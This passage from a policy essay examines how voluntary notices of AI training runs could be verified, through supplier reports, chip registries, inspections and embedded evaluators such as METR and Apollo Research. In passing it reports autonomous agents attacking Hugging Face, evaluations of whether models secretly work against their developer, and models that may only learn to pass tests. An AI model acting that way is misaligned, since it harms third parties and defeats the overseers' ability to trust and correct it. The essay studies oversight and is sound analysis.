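The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI during the summer and reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A company that expects to hand over its records has less to lose by publishing its own account. California's law already required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, though it is unclear how many of these incidents qualified.

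Disclosure can also help a company's reputation. In its account of the pause, OpenAI described new safety measures, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Readers could conclude both that something had gone wrong and that the company was careful. The public evidence does not show which of these motives mattered most.

The disclosures are evidence against the simple model of notice, in which a party stays silent about anything others are unlikely to detect. They are weaker evidence that developers would announce training runs. Competitors can do little with news of a finished pause, but they could use news of a large run that has just begun to estimate when a new model will arrive. Outsiders also don't know how many similar incidents the companies kept to themselves, so they cannot calculate a compliance rate.

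### New pledges and the missing governments

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

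An incident alert is easier to promise than a training-run notice because a company sends one only if something goes wrong. It is also less useful as a warning, since other governments would hear about a dangerous model after an accident rather than when the developer began to train it.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The proposal covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Training-run notices would fit under disclosure, but the proposal does not single them out. The G20 includes the two most important governments, those of the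 United States and China, but its drawback is that it works by consensus, as the Code does.

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting led to an exchange of notices about training runs or releases. The nuclear promise was easier to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI, and neither had to reveal anything about its AI projects.

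### How the predictions have fared

The first prediction was that many members of a voluntary scheme would have little to declare. The Hiroshima reports support this prediction. Only about four of the 35 reports from 2026 came from companies at or near the frontier. Others came from the Paris transport operator RATP, several consultancies and a Korean preparatory school that had also reported in 2025. But the prediction was easy to get right, because the OECD deliberately made the new questionnaire more attractive to small organisations. The small firms also did not take the place of the leading developers, which were among the first to report.

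As predicted, developers mainly announce training runs that outsiders would learn about anyway. Nine of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published a roadmap of future models, features or products, but customers would see most of those on release. OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of an unreleased mathematics model was an exception, though it advertised a success. No leading developer routinely reports failed runs or models it keeps for itself. The prediction does not hold for hidden events in general, because Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of accidents they might have kept secret.

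Developers have disclosed little about training compute and methods, as predicted. Five of the 13 companies in the index disclosed the size of their training data, and outsiders cannot use what developers publish to estimate the size of most runs to within a factor of three. Developers have disclosed more about dangerous abilities than predicted. Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and even Google's late report on Gemini covered hacking. Such results can reassure customers and regulators without showing competitors how to build the model.

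It is too early to judge whether developers will suspend their notices when a rival does not reciprocate. One hint that they might came in April 2025, when OpenAI revised its safety framework and said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan. That policy concerns safeguards, not disclosure, but the reasoning resembles Russia's in 2008. There is also evidence against it. After xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, OpenAI still published one with GPT-5 the next month. Companies that declined to report to the Transparency Index in 2025 did not blame their rivals. One said that its staff were too busy, and another that it did not consider itself an AI developer.

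At least one major rival has stayed out of each recent scheme, which fits the last prediction, although the absent parties were not always the expected ones. Meta and xAI never reported under the Hiroshima code, and Google, the US government and China did not sign the Paris Call. The Hiroshima rules excluded Chinese companies, but the organisers in Seoul admitted them, and Zhipu AI signed there. No government has offered the leading American and Chinese developers a scheme for exchanging notices on equal terms, so nobody has tested whether they would take part.

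## What could take the place of launch detection

Russia could track the 1995 research rocket without Norway's permission. No sensor lets one country track another's AI training in the same way, but several weaker kinds of evidence could each confirm part of a training-run notice without treaty inspectors.

| Evidence | Who checks it | What it can confirm | Cost in secrecy | Status in December 2026 |
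| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier reports | National government | A customer had enough computing power for the declared run | Customer's name and total use | Proposed; the US order that provided for them ended in January 2025 |
| Matching notices to releases | Anyone with both lists | A released model had an earlier notice | Low | Possible under EU law, otherwise only an idea |
| Reports by employees | Regulator | A specific undeclared run took place | Hard to predict | Some legal protection in California |
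| Data-centre visits | Visiting inspectors | Number and type of chips | Layout and equipment of the site | Proposed |
| Evidence from chips | Auditor | Whether chips are busy, or how much computing a run took | Low in principle | Mostly research |
| Evaluators with standing access | An organisation the developer admits | Anything within the agreed scope | High towards the evaluator, lower towards the public | Began in October 2026 |

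### Cloud companies and chip makers

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many they rent and for how long, because it bills them. The main run in the earlier worked example used 100,000 chips for about 21 days, or 50 million chip-hours. From that total, an official could estimate the largest run possible without having to guess the number of chips or the duration, as a satellite analyst must. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the estimate is 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At full speed, which no real run reaches, it would be 1.8 × 10²⁶. A developer that had announced a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have needed only about 7 per cent of the hours it paid for. It might have used the rest for something else, such as serving customers, so officials could ask about the difference but could not treat the bill as proof of an undeclared run.

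A customer could avoid attention by dividing its work among cloud companies. If three companies each supplied 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none would see a customer above the American threshold of 10²⁶, although the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. To catch this, one office would have to collect the companies' reports and add them up.

The 2023 US executive order provided for reports on large data centres and on large jobs that foreign customers ran on American-owned machines. While it was in force, Belfield proposed going further by giving auditors continuous, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. He also proposed a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, with records of each change of owner and random audits to be added later. The registry would help with developers that own their data centres, because they still buy chips even though they don't rent computing from a cloud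 company.

Some suppliers have a financial interest in the developers they would be reporting on. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so the companies best placed to report a missing notice would sometimes lose money by doing so. A legal duty to report would solve much of that problem, but a foreign government would still learn only what the supplier's own government chose to pass on.

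### Matching notices to releases

Every released model could carry the reference number of the notice that announced its training. Officials could then find releases with no notice, and they could also count the models that a company had announced but not released:

unreleased models = notices sent − models released − runs reported as abandoned

If a company has sent six notices, released three models and abandoned one run, two models are still in training or in use inside the company, and officials can ask which applies to each. The number of releases is public, so the developer cannot adjust it to match its notices, whereas in the Code's yearly declarations the same government supplies both of the numbers that other states compare.

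The recipient would have to record when each notice arrived, so that it could identify any that a developer sent only after training. The release form could also include a question about which other models had produced training data for the new one. A company that distilled a public model from a secret one would then have to name the secret one or lie, so the check would cover some models that the public never sees.

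The European Commission receives notifications of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and can see which models reach its market, so it could start matching the two now. Developers would lose little secrecy, since they have to reveal most of this information on release day anyway.

### Employees

Many engineers know about a large training run, and any of them could report that the developer gave no notice of it. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who take concerns to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting such concerns anonymously.

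SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover an employee who reports an undeclared training run. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which may exclude the engineer who schedules the chips. Skipping a voluntary notice also does not violate SB 53 or, in most cases, any other law, so an employee who reported the omission might have no protection unless the run itself was dangerous. Companies that joined a notice scheme could address both problems by promising in their employment contracts that any employee may report a missing notice to a named government office.

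The employee might need to disclose only the month and approximate size of the run. The office could compare this with the notices it held and drop the matter if one matched. Without such a channel, an employee is more likely to go to a journalist, possibly with documents that reveal far more than the company's failure to submit a notice.

### Visits and evidence from chips

A guided tour of a data centre would reveal as little as the Code's launch-site visits. With a chip registry, visitors would have something definite to do, which is to compare the numbers on the chips with the numbers in the registry. They would not have to check them all. If a share *f* of the chips does not match and the visitors check *s* chips at random,

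chance of finding a discrepancy = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If 1 per cent of the chips are wrong, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million. But the inspectors have to choose the sample, and they learn nothing about chips in another building. Belfield would also have them look for tampering and compare their findings with the usage reports. A company might accept this from its own government and still refuse foreign inspectors, who would see how the site was laid out and protected.

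An accurate count of chips doesn't show what they computed. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with something else cannot solve it in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, so the developer gives up very little secrecy. However, frontier developers keep most of their chips busy all the time, and a late answer could just mean that a chip was serving customers. The method would be better suited to checking a promised pause, when the chips should be idle.

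Researchers have also suggested checking a declared run by repeating parts of it. The developer would keep a record of the training data and save copies of the model at regular intervals. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation and check whether it led from one saved copy to the next. Repeating 20 intervals, each a thousandth of the run in the worked example, would take 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about ten hours on the same cluster. This could confirm the size of the run quite precisely. The inspector would need the developer's data and parameters, and would therefore have to work in a secure place that neither side could secretly copy from. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repetition may not match exactly.

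Repeating a declared run can show that it happened, but cannot rule out an undeclared one. To do that, an inspector would have to account for nearly all the time of nearly all the chips, including those that served customers. The 2025 study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections and other kinds of access can often replace them. Belfield likewise puts on-chip features, such as location tracking, after the registry and the audits. Features that exist only in new chips would also not cover the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist.

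### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of a final version to catch it.

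METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a different schedule. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed four-week period, whether or not they were about to release anything. This was closer to a periodic declaration, but it involved an outside evaluator.

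In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models.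 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The table shows what each evaluator does at the two companies.

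| Evaluator and host | Subject | Size or length | Main limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Six staff | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff, four months | Information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
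| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Initial phase covers one run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Open-ended | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

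The publication terms differ in ways that matter for a notice scheme. Apollo Research's team may explain the conditions of its work and how they affected its conclusions (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told the team, the team can publish the refusal.

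Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, promises a public list of the requests OpenAI granted and refused. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will examine at least one unreleased OpenAI model, but it cannot publish its results on that model. Training-run notices would be most informative for unreleased models.

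The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", OpenAI's messaging system, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The arrangement is of little use to a whistleblower, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

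### What the evaluators have found so far

METR's first large assessment under its new access suggests that an insider can learn much that the public may not get to see. In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks of using AI to automate its own research. The public version said that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

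The public statement was true by that measure, but it sounded more reassuring than the private report, and no satellite could have revealed the difference. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

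Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the narrow categories in the October announcement. Still, the terms had improved since the summer. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it requested no redactions.

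None of the assessments covers training-run notices. METR's work at OpenAI comes closest because it examines one large run in detail, but OpenAI chose the run, so METR may learn a great deal about it without learning whether there are others. Anthropic says it cannot publish computing and training information for commercial reasons, so an evaluator might see an undeclared run and be unable to mention it.

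A developer could solve this by agreeing in advance not to redact one sentence, in which the evaluator states whether it knows of any run above the threshold for which the developer gave no notice. The sentence would reveal almost nothing to competitors. The evaluator would also need access to the company's chip schedule. Without it, a statement that the evaluator knows of no such run would mean only that nobody had told it about one.

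Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI safety. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, companies rarely make claims precise enough to be proved false, and their models may just have learned to pass the tests. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can work out standards together. Her objection is strong against a claim that a model is safe, but much weaker against a training-run notice, because whether a company started a run above 10²⁶ FLOP in March has a definite answer that an evaluator with access to the right records could find.

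### A guest compared with a rival's radar

An outside evaluator can learn more about a training run than any missile-warning system can show about a launch. Radar shows a rocket's path but not its payload or purpose, while an evaluator can read the training plan, question the engineers and test the model. However, the developer grants this access and can withdraw it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners represent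 a government, and a bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings.

The earlier model of notice can include this difference. Suppose a developer trains a model only for its own use. The secret is worth 3, getting caught without a notice would cost 10, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding out. An evaluator inside the company raises that chance to 80 per cent, so silence now has an expected loss of 8 and notice looks like the better choice. But the developer can end the evaluator's access before it starts the run. If that step costs the developer *E*, the expected loss from silence becomes

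E + (0.1 × 10) = E + 1

Giving notice is then the better choice only if *E* is greater than 2. These numbers are invented, but they show that the evaluator's usefulness depends on how much removing it would hurt the company. If a company expelled a well-known evaluator in the middle of its work, the press would notice, and the expulsion would itself be a warning. Letting a six-week pilot lapse, or agreeing to a narrower scope for the next one, would attract much less attention. A law that required access would make *E* large. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

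The evaluator also reassures fewer people than a rival's radar does. The Chinese government has no particular reason to believe an American nonprofit that works in an American company's office, and the US government would be just as sceptical of a Chinese institute in Hangzhou. The United States trusts its evidence about Russian launches because its own satellites collect it. Two governments could each nominate evaluators for the other's companies, but those companies would fear espionage, with some reason. Evaluators also see only the companies that invite them, whereas radar can track launches by countries that never joined the Code.

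### Whether weak schemes become stronger

Belfield expects modest arrangements to grow. He argues that once companies report their training runs and data centres, the system itself creates pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free-riding. The international controls on nuclear energy took decades to build. Gyges, by contrast, calls the idea of METR as a check on Anthropic "so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight". On this view, a weak scheme is dangerous because it reassures the public and gives companies an argument against a binding one.

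The Code's record counts against the optimistic view. Its membership and the number of declarations have grown, but the habit of reporting has not led countries to report more. The Code still covers the same kinds of launch as in 2002. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention went a little further by expanding their yearly forms, but negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001.

Communication channels have a better record of supporting later treaties than the habit of sending notices does. The risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 later carried thousands of messages under binding nuclear treaties, including New START. The two governments negotiated those treaties separately, and not because they had got used to sending launch notices, but they already had a way to exchange the data.

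The Code offers little support for the pessimistic view either. There is no sign that any government switched off a radar because it trusted the notices, and the Code did not displace a binding missile treaty, since none was close to agreement in 2002. Both dangers are greater in AI. A government with no sensors of its own may rely on the notices it receives, and binding rules are a real alternative, with one law in force in Europe and bills before Congress. A company that already hosts evaluators could tell legislators that a law is unnecessary.

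Voluntary promises in AI have sometimes led to law, however. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to do so. The state's legislature didn't need every company's consent, whereas any subscriber to the Code can block a change to it. The terms for evaluators also improved within months, but probably more because of public alarm about runaway agents than because of familiarity with METR. OpenAI's scheme was also weaker than its chief executive had promised.

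The difference between the Code and SB 53 suggests that a notice scheme is more likely to grow if its members do not make the final decisions about its rules. Developers could agree at the start that a regulator will review the threshold and the deadline on fixed dates, and that its decision will apply to every company that remains a member. Companies could still leave, but they would have to do so publicly, and none of them could block changes to the rules for the others.
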